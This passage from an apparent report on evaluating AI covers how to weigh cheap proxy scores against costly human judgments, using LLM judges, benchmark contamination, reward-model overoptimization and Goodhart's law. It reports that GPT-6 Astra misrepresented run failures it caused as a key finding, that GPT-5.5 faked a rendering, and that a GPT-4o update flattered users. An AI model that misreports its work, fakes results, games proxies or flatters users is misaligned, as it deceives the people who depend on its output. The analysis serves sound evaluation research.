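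Adding more judges of the same kind helps much less. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on three tasks about whether one sentence follows from or best explains others. Because the judges made similar mistakes, they were worth only about two independent votes. Their combined answers matched the distribution of human answers about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 people would, and an unlimited number of similar judges would raise that to only an estimated 2.4 to 4.0. Replacing one or two strong but redundant judges in a small panel with weaker ones that made different mistakes improved both diversity and accuracy. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) proposes a way to choose among judges with different prices and strengths under one budget.

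The limit also applies only to unbiased estimates, so a blend can exceed it. In the first blend example, the tests provided as much information as 25 reviews because their bias was known to vary by only about 2 points between assistants. A method that measures the bias from scratch can't use that knowledge. The blend can therefore save more labels when a new assistant resembles the old ones, but labels are needed to check whether it does.

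## Where cheap scores and costly judgments of AI have disagreed

When developers use labels to check whether a new system resembles the old ones, they sometimes find that it doesn't. In several cases since 2023, developers or outside researchers had both a cheap score and a more direct judgment of the same system, and the two supported different decisions.

### Two models level on an index and 17 points apart at work

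The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the AI research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work. When graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

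The percentage is the share of items on a grading rubric that a model's work satisfied, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch*, in their summary of an October round with earlier models. They count 65% as a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. The average may also come mostly from the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

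The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* argues that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades, so it might not catch their mistakes. In the paper's example, GPT-5.5 faked a 3D rendering. A grader has to open the project and inspect the geometry to spot the fake, and a judge that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

Hand grading takes so much work that Epoch could grade only a few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centers. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee would, and made one attempt per task without human help.

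| Model | Round | Index score | Hand-graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

Scores from different rounds may not be comparable. Epoch removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and dropping tasks that models have mastered lowers their average scores.

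If the November round was about the same size, the 17-point gap comes from roughly a dozen pairs of outputs. Suppose the gap between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the average gap has a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, so 17 points is a little over two standard errors. The uncertainty is greater if tasks in the same area favor the same model.

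When the index is tied, any blend that gives the hand grades some weight puts Fable 5.2 ahead, but by less than 17 points. Suppose that models with equal index scores typically differ by 10 points on Epoch's work. The blend formula then gives the hand grades a weight of 100 / (100 + 57) = 0.64, so the estimated gap is about 11 points, and the probability that Fable 5.2 is really better at this work is about 96%. That is enough for Epoch to choose Fable 5.2 if the prices are similar, but not enough to plan around a 17-point advantage.

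A buyer with different work might choose a different model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, law and finance, but call it bad at software engineering. The overall index score can hide this kind of difference. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but behind by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that wants a coding assistant could improve its proxy for free by using only the software part of the index, before paying for any hand grading. It should also ignore small differences. Mantell and Stewart give the same two models overall scores of 169 and 166, so a single model's published score can vary by as much as the gap between the leaders.

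### Passing the tests and getting merged

The tests in SWE-bench Verified were a good proxy for coding ability when the benchmark was new, but became a worse one as models improved. By February 2026, the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its models' scores. OpenAI's audit had found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%. The leading models were already within three points of that, so most further gains would have to come from flawed tasks.

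Models could make such gains by remembering the answers. The benchmark's tasks come from public code that many AI developers use for training, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which was correct.

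The two faults make each other worse. A model that has seen the original fix can pass an unfair test, while one that writes a correct patch from scratch fails it. The bias depends on each model's training data, so subtracting one average offset from every score won't remove it. In the coding example from the first section, the tests' bias had a standard deviation of 2 points, and the tests and 25 reviews each got half the weight. If contamination raises that standard deviation to 6 points, the tests' weight falls to 4 / (36 + 4), or 10%.

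The expert judgments behind the benchmark were also unreliable. When OpenAI created it in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove the unfair ones. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives an earlier estimate that 5–10% of the remaining tasks had errors, well below the 16% that OpenAI's audit implies. The auditors had two advantages over the original reviewers. At least six engineers examined each task, and test runs had already narrowed the audit to tasks that a strong model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

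Even so, they missed problems elsewhere. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

METR's comparison with maintainers measures the opposite error, in which tests accept patches that people would refuse. The 24-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points, which rises to about 4.3 after including the uncertainty in the correction for reviewer noise, since that correction rests on only 47 reviews of human patches. The gap is still far too large to be chance. METR also tried a more lenient criterion, accepting a patch if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met it, and the models' average gap was 24 points even without that correction.

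An earlier METR comparison tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 18 harder tasks. The model passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR's own reviewers judged none of its patches ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines of changed code, against about 17 in the later comparison, so applying a single correction to test scores for all coding work would be badly wrong for some of it.

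The maintainers' reviews are strong evidence that the tests overstate quality on average, but they are much less useful for ranking models of similar quality. Each model attempted 95 tasks, so its corrected acceptance rate has a standard error of about 6 points. If the amount by which the tests overstate quality varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors are unrelated, the blend formula puts only about 39% of the weight on the reviews when comparing models.

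The reviews are also weak evidence about progress. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for one of the three projects it had the opposite sign. If a forecaster's prior for this difference has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points a year, the estimate of 9.6 shrinks to about 4, so the forecaster should lower any projection based on the tests by less than half as much as the reviews alone suggest.

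Cognition designed FrontierCode to keep the maintainers' judgment but remove its noise by holding every model to the same written requirements. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, the rubric covers correct behavior, damage to existing functions, style and the project's conventions. Each model's score averages five runs, and a run scores zero if the model looked up the solution online. Version 2.0, launched in October 2026, also assesses whether a maintainer would merge the change. Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 had the best score in its comparison, at 49.1%, so there is still plenty of room to distinguish strong models.

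With fresh reviews, one reviewer may notice a problem that another overlooks, but a requirement missing from a written rubric is missing for every patch. Occasional blind reviews of high-scoring patches would reveal the omission, while averaging more runs won't. Epoch AI lists version 1.1 as having too little public information to judge its quality.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI had favorable data from users and unfavorable impressions from a few experts about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It followed the data and released the update on April 25. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. OpenAI described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

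OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the other signals used in training. These ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a useful one. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI concluded that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

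Adding a signal to a blend can reverse what training encourages. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on thumbs-up ratings. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, flattery lowers the total by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If they have 40%, it raises the total by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. Flattery starts to raise the total when the ratings' weight passes one-third, so a modest adjustment can make training favor behavior it used to discourage. The safe weights also depend on how hard the model is trained.

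Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but they hadn't explicitly identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked it for launch decisions. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

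The experts' comments were too vague to justify abandoning the update, but they could have justified a delay. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioral problem. Expert testers express doubts about 60% of those and 15% of the others, while A/B tests look good for 70% of the bad updates and 95% of the good ones. After good A/B results and some doubts from experts, the probability of a serious problem is

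(0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.15 × 0.95) = 13%.

The update is still probably fine. But a delay that would let OpenAI find and fix any problem is worthwhile if launching a bad update would do more than about seven times as much harm as the delay. These rates are invented, and OpenAI may not have known the real ones. A developer can estimate the real rates by recording testers' doubts before every launch and checking later which updates went wrong.

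OpenAI has since said it will consider blocking a launch if qualitative evidence points to behavioral problems, even when A/B tests look good. Averaging all the ratings together could easily have missed this problem. If 5,000 users and 5 experts each count as one rating, the experts barely affect the average, even though they were looking for faults that ordinary users may not notice or may even enjoy.

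### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies face the same choice when they rank posts. They can record every user's clicks, likes and replies at almost no cost, while asking people what they want to see takes those people's time and produces few answers. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, by Milli, Carroll and colleagues, compared the two measures on Twitter in February 2023.

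The researchers recruited 806 users and collected tweets from each person's real timeline, which Twitter ranked mainly by predicted engagement, along with the tweets that person would have seen if the newest posts came first. Participants then rated tweets from both timelines without being told which was which. They reported what emotions each tweet expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because each person rated both kinds, differences between people couldn't explain the results.

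Among political tweets, 62% of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Readers said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer them to the chronological ones. Across all tweets, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. Engagement was therefore a reasonable proxy for what people wanted overall but a poor one for what they wanted in political tweets.

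These ratings are noisy, but averaging them over hundreds of people makes a comparison between two timelines fairly precise. The noise matters much more when a platform ranks one person's feed, because it needs a value for each tweet and the survey provides at most one answer per person and tweet. A sensible blend would keep engagement as the main source of information about individual tweets and use the surveys to correct engagement's bias on recognizable kinds of content. For example, if readers regularly say they don't want angry political tweets even though they reply to them, the platform can subtract a fixed amount from the scores of such tweets without surveying anyone about each one.

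The researchers also reordered the collected tweets by readers' stated preferences alone. This reduced anger and hostility, but mostly by removing hostile tweets from the other side, so it might have strengthened echo chambers. The researchers could only reorder tweets that one of the two timelines had already selected. They also took people's answers at face value, though some people may have described the feed they thought they ought to want. Stated preference is probably closer than engagement to what is good for users, but it has its own biases.

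### When the cheap score deserves more weight

Expert judgments can be so inconsistent that adding an automatic grader helps a lot. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, industry experts compare outputs. The Center for AI Safety cites it as evidence against relying on automatic judges, because its automatic grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. But if the experts often disagree, a gap that small can also be a reason to use the grader.

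Suppose two experts agree on 70% of comparisons and the grader agrees with an expert on 65%. If each side wins about half the time, these rates correspond to correlations of 0.40 and 0.30. After correcting for the experts' noise as before, the correlation with the target is √0.40 = 0.63 for a single expert and 0.30 / 0.63 = 0.47 for the grader. Under the usual assumption of unrelated errors, one grader verdict contains a little over 40% as much information as one expert verdict, at a tiny fraction of the price. Leaving the grader out would waste much of the available information if there were one expert per comparison, but would hardly matter if there were ten. The grader should get less weight if it favors some models over others.

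Developers face a similar problem when they use small training runs to decide how to build a large model. They want the model to give correct answers, but its measured accuracy can rise and fall from one saved version to the next without reflecting a lasting change. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this affects different benchmarks. It defines a benchmark's signal as how widely it separates the scores of different models, and its noise as how much one model's score varies between versions saved near the end of training. The study evaluated 375 models, with 60 million to 32 billion parameters, on 30 benchmarks.

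Comparisons between small models held up more reliably at larger scale when the benchmark had a higher signal-to-noise ratio. Replacing accuracy with a less direct measure, the probability that a model assigns to the text of a correct answer, often raised this ratio. This probability reflects small improvements that don't yet change any answer from wrong to right. It led to better decisions, even though it is further from what users experience.

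The arithmetic is the same as in a choice between tests and reviews. Suppose one small model is really 2 points more accurate than another, and each model's measured accuracy has noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. Comparing one accuracy measurement from each model identifies the better model 76% of the time. If the probability measure has negligible noise and ranks 90% of such pairs correctly, it is more reliable than that single comparison. Averaging four independent accuracy measurements for each model would raise the 76% to 92%, making accuracy the more reliable measure.

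Heineman and colleagues found that averaging over several saved versions of a model consistently helped, though neighboring versions are too alike to count as independent measurements. Removing the noisiest parts of a benchmark also made its overall score more reliable. Removing parts requires more care than averaging, because those that remain may no longer cover everything the developer wants the model to do. A benchmark selected only for its signal-to-noise ratio could consistently separate models on the wrong ability.

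## How stronger selection changes the best weights

A developer can select lightly on a score, by keeping the better of two patches, or heavily, by keeping the best of a thousand or training a model for weeks to score well. Heavier selection can call for more weight on the valid measure and less on the proxy, depending on how the errors are distributed and whether the developer is choosing among finished outputs or training the system that writes them.

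### When the number of candidates makes no difference

Suppose the coding assistant writes n patches for each bug and keeps the one with the highest score. If score and quality are jointly normal across patches, the chosen patch is better than average by an expected

ρ × σ × eₙ,

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality, σ is the standard deviation of quality, and eₙ is the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The weights affect only ρ, and n affects only eₙ. The weights that give the highest correlation are therefore best for every n.

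In the earlier example, the tests had a correlation of 0.8 with quality, and a single review had a correlation of 0.5. If their errors are unrelated, the best blend gives the review 16% of the weight and has a correlation of 0.82 with quality. The table shows the expected gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Patches compared | eₙ | Tests alone | One review alone | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
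| 4 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.41 | 0.88 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 | 2.67 |

The best weights are still 84% for the tests and 16% for the review, because one more point on the tests still predicts as much extra quality as before. A developer who looks only at correlations among the winners could easily conclude that the review should get more weight. Among the top 1% of patches by test score, the tests correlate just 0.38 with quality and the review 0.35. Among the top 0.1%, the review is slightly ahead, at 0.34 against 0.33. The tests' correlation falls mainly because the winners' test scores are so close together.

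### Why a stricter launch threshold favors the proxy

Under the launch rule Chou analyzed, a stricter significance threshold shifts weight toward the proxy. In the worked example with 10,000 users per group, the proxy gets 6% of the weight with no significance threshold, 21% at the 5% level, 33% at the 1% level and 48% at the 0.1% level.

This happens because the company measures the threshold in standard errors. A noisy blend has large standard errors, so few good changes pass. Best-of-n has no such penalty because it always keeps one patch, however noisy the score is. Precise metrics are often less aligned with the north star, so a company that tightens its threshold out of caution may end up relying more on the metric with the larger bias.

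A strict threshold can also be a reason to run larger experiments, because Chou's argument for running more experiments instead of larger ones holds only up to a threshold of about 2.4 standard errors.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when selection leaves the best weights unchanged, the winner's score is too high on average, as in the earlier example of a hundred equally good assistants. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

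When three alternatives are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. This overestimate shrinks when the alternatives truly differ, but more slowly than the original paper reported. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an average overestimate of 0.54, not 0.22, when the true values are one standard deviation apart, even though the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time. With 30 equally good alternatives, the overestimate is about 2 standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

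Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean, the expected true value given the estimate and prior knowledge of how much true values vary. When true values and errors are normally distributed, this moves each estimate toward the average, and moves noisier estimates further. If all the estimates are equally noisy, their order stays the same and only the expectations change.

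When some measurements are noisier than others, the correction can change which option is chosen. A reader's comment on the same post describes ten boxes of gold coins. One has an accurate label of 50. The other nine have labels with large random errors, and the highest of these is 60. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of about 71.5. The errors alone would produce a variance of 66.5, so only about 7% of the variance seems to reflect real differences between the boxes. The correction lowers the 60 to 49.4, just below the accurate 50. Each of the nine boxes held 45 coins. The same correction should be applied when a patch with one enthusiastic review competes with a patch that has ten good ones.

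This calculation uses the spread of the candidates as the prior, which is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a similar but rarely cited article a year later. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2025) reports a newer version that performed well in simulations even when its assumptions about sampling and selection did not hold.

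If patches are independent, a patch's expected quality given its test score and review (its posterior mean) doesn't depend on how many others it beat. Choosing the patch with the highest posterior mean is therefore the best rule at every n, whatever the distributions. When everything is normal, the posterior mean is a weighted sum of the two scores, so the same weights are best at every n. With other distributions it usually isn't a weighted sum, and the best fixed weights can then change with n.

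### Goodhart's law and its varieties

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Keith Hoskin reworded the idea, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four types of *Goodhart's law* by cause. In the *regressional* type, selection favors options with lucky errors, as in the optimizer's curse. In the *extremal* type, the relationship between proxy and target fails for extreme or unfamiliar cases. In the *causal* type, raising the proxy doesn't raise the target, as in the surrogate paradox. In the *adversarial* type, someone games the measure.

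El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify cases by outcome instead. They write the measure as the goal plus an error and examine the outputs whose measure exceeds a rising threshold. Goodhart's law is *weak* if further selection becomes useless and *strong* if it becomes harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a *benign* variety, in which the measure's correlation with the goal among the selected outputs falls to zero but the goal keeps rising. The normal case above is benign, and they prove that it remains benign when the goal and the error are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

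Stronger selection can stop helping when errors have thicker tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors unrelated to it. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, the winners' average goal rises and then levels off as selection gets stronger. If the errors follow a power law, which makes very large values much more common, the average rises and then falls back to what random choice would give.

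A poor output needs a larger error than a good one to exceed a high threshold. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error tends to exceed it. Among outputs that pass the threshold, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the poorer ones.

When a measure's errors are small and follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that harm can begin once the share of outputs kept falls to about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.99, that share is the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But the threshold depends heavily on the goal's own tail. In one example where the goal also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, harm began only when selection kept fewer than about one output in 4 million. When the goal has the thicker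 tail, strict selection on the measure works very well.

### One overrated patch in a thousand

Suppose the tests measure quality exactly, except that they overrate one patch in 1,000 by 10 standard deviations of quality. Across all patches, they still correlate 0.95 with quality. A single review has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 and correlates 0.71 with quality.

| Patches compared | Chance of an overrated patch | Gain, tests alone | Gain, one review alone | Best weight on review | Gain, best blend |
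|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.09 | 0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 1.77 | 0% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.37 | 2.29 | About 80% | 2.48 |

If an overrated patch is present, it nearly always wins, even though its quality is only average. This hardly matters with 10 patches, but with 1,000 it happens so often that selecting by the tests gives worse results than it did with 10. The formula based on error variances would give the review 9% of the weight at every n, which is far too little for 1,000 patches. If the review has 80% of the weight, the overrating adds only 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to the blend, usually too little to lift an average patch above the best of the others.

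Ignoring patches that score above 5.7 on the tests would work better than changing the weights. Such a patch is more likely overrated than really that good, because fewer than one patch in 100 million is. Ignoring them would bring the gain from the tests alone back to nearly 3.24. This works because the overrated patches have implausibly high scores. If the tests overrated them by 3 points instead, their scores would look like those of excellent patches, and only another measure could tell the two apart.

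### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general results of this type. It calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is unrelated to quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the winners' average quality returns to the average of all outputs as the score threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than exponential and quality has no upper limit, the winners' average quality rises without limit.

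If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, giving the proxy less weight only delays the problem until selection is stricter. A heavy-tailed error multiplied by 0.2 is still heavy-tailed, so sufficiently strict selection will favor options with extreme errors unless the developer caps the proxy or gives it zero weight. Kwa and colleagues note that caps introduce errors of their own when the target is also heavy-tailed. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

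By the same reasoning, stricter selection can shift the best weights toward the proxy. This happens if reviewers occasionally enter a perfect score by mistake, while the tests' errors are always small. Taking the median of several reviews would reduce the problem, since independent reviewers rarely make the same mistake.

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily protect training from heavy-tailed errors either. Suppose an output has a 1/t³ chance of being overrated by more than t points. If training causes 1% of the model's outputs to be overrated by at least 1,000 points and otherwise leaves its behavior unchanged, the average score rises by at least 10 points, while the KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15 nats. If one output in 100,000 is overrated by at least a million points instead, the score still rises by at least 10 points, and the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats.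 Average quality hardly changes in either case.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such solutions exist, but not that training will find them. They also checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of sampled texts. The score distributions mostly looked light-tailed. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors.

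### When errors depend on quality

Reward models with light-tailed scores can still fail under strong optimization, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because error and quality are dependent. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from average quality and has normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 for the rest. It is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are not heavy-tailed.

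Even so, outputs scoring above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those scoring above 3 average only 0.34. Most of the very high scores come from middling outputs whose errors happened to raise their scores. Reviewers who easily recognize excellent and terrible patches but disagree widely about ordinary ones would produce this pattern. The valid measure causes the problem here, so giving it more weight under stricter selection could make the selected outputs worse.

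Selection can do much more damage when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but has a thicker tail where the goal value is lower. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value of the selected outputs falls without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly on poor outputs, and the goal value falls toward its minimum. It falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine the harm.

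To detect such dependence, a developer needs valid measurements of high-scoring outputs as well as randomly chosen ones, because the average error over all outputs can be zero even when the error in the selected outputs is large.

### Outputs unlike those already measured

Training can also lead to outputs for which the old correlation no longer holds. If greater bias lowers the tests' correlation with quality from 0.8 on familiar patches to 0.3 on unfamiliar ones, the best weight on a single review rises from 16% to 77%, even though the review's accuracy hasn't changed.

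In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues tested how often optimizing a proxy eventually reduces the true reward. They used small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states, with proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Karwowski and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy, or rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point in a many-sided solid, and each reward function to a direction. Training moves the point in the proxy's direction until it meets a face of the solid, then moves it along that face. This change of direction can lower the true reward. If the proxy and true reward directions are less than 90 degrees apart, the true reward almost always improves at first, so early improvement is weak evidence that more training will help.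 They use this geometry to derive a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall in true reward.

Limiting how far a model moves from its starting point also limits how much more the proxy can overrate its outputs, but only loosely. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, shows that if a proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, moving by a KL divergence of d can increase the average overrating by at most M√(d/2). Choosing the best of 4 outputs gives a d of about 0.64 nats, which still allows an increase of 56% of M. Guaranteeing an increase of at most 10% of M would require a d of at most 0.02 nats.

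### Selection, prompting and training on the same proxy

Wahi compares three ways of optimizing the same two proxies, using an exact calculation with five invented outputs rather than an experiment on language models.

| Output | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
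| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The average true reward starts at 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. When best-of-n uses this proxy, the true reward peaks at 0.68 with 8 samples, falls to 0.35 with 64 and approaches 0.10 with thousands. Wahi represents weight training by a flexible shift in the probabilities, and prompting by a limited shift along one fixed direction. Under the flexible shift, the true reward reaches 0.67 and then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Under the limited shift, it ends at 0.60 because the shift can't concentrate probability on the rarest output.

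Proxy B overrates the most common output, and both selection and weight training lower the true reward from the start. Prompting ends at 0.04, so its limited reach does not protect against an error close to the model's usual behavior. None of the three methods is safest for every proxy.

The weight needed to correct each proxy depends on how much higher it scores a bad output than the best one. If the developer blends an unbiased measure of true reward into proxy A, output c gets the highest average score once that measure has just over 20% of the weight. Proxy B needs just over 5%, even though it does harm immediately when uncorrected. Stronger optimization doesn't change either threshold, but it increases the harm from using a weight below it.

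Wahi also describes a working system in which an automatic prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system did not identify defects any more precisely. A judge can agree well with people on ordinary outputs and still have a rare weakness that dominates after optimization.

### Training averages out noise but learns bias

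In a single round of selection, noise and bias do equal harm if the two scores have normally distributed errors and the same correlation with quality. Picking the highest-scoring of n outputs then works equally well with either score. Training is different because it scores many outputs and reinforces the features that high-scoring ones share. A persistent error linked to some feature therefore rewards that feature every time, while fresh noise, which is unrelated to any feature, slows learning without consistently rewarding the wrong thing.

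Suppose the tests score one style of patch 2 points too high, while each review is unbiased but has noise of 10 points. Averaging independent reviews of patches in that style reduces the noise to 2 points after 25 reviews and 0.2 points after 2,500, but the tests' error stays at 2 points. With the earlier formula, n / (n + 25), the best weight on the reviews rises from 50% to 99%. In this case, longer training calls for more weight on the reviews, as long as people keep reviewing new outputs.

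Training may score far more outputs than people could review, so developers usually fit a reward model to a limited set of labels and use its scores. The noise in those labels then becomes persistent error in the scores. Suppose there are 100 equally good styles, a single review has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the reward model learns each style's value from four reviews. Its error for each style has a standard deviation of 10/√4 = 5 points, and it will overrate its top-ranked style by about 12.5 points on average. Training then favors that style. With 100 reviews per style from the start, the expected overrating would be only 2.5 points.

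The n in the weighting formula should therefore count independent labels, not the outputs the reward model scores. With four reviews per style, the reward model should get 4/29, or about 14%, of the weight in a blend with the tests, even if it scores a million outputs during training.

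## How much optimization a finite set of labels can support

The number of independent labels also determines how hard a developer can usefully optimize against a reward model. This limit rises only slowly with more labels, and random noise in the labels may lower it less than one would expect.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model's scores for two patches imply a probability that reviewers will prefer the first. Scores of 2 and 1, for example, imply a probability of 73%. Training reduces the average *loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the reviewer preferred the first patch and 1.31 otherwise. The company then freezes the reward model and optimizes the assistant against it, through best-of-n or reinforcement learning.

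*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained summarizing models to varying degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### The rise and fall of the gold reward

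Measuring this curve precisely would take a very large number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, the *gold reward*, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

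As they optimized against a proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n reaches its highest gold reward, 1, at a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 candidates. By 16 nats, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

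Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. Using a larger model to write the outputs hardly changed where the peak came. A KL penalty made reinforcement learning stop earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so a safe KL limit for one method doesn't apply to the other.

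The same curve fits *direct alignment* methods, which train on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning predicted how often GPT-4 preferred the outputs of models trained this way with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β change with the amount of data. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially.

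### A limit that grows with the logarithm of the labels

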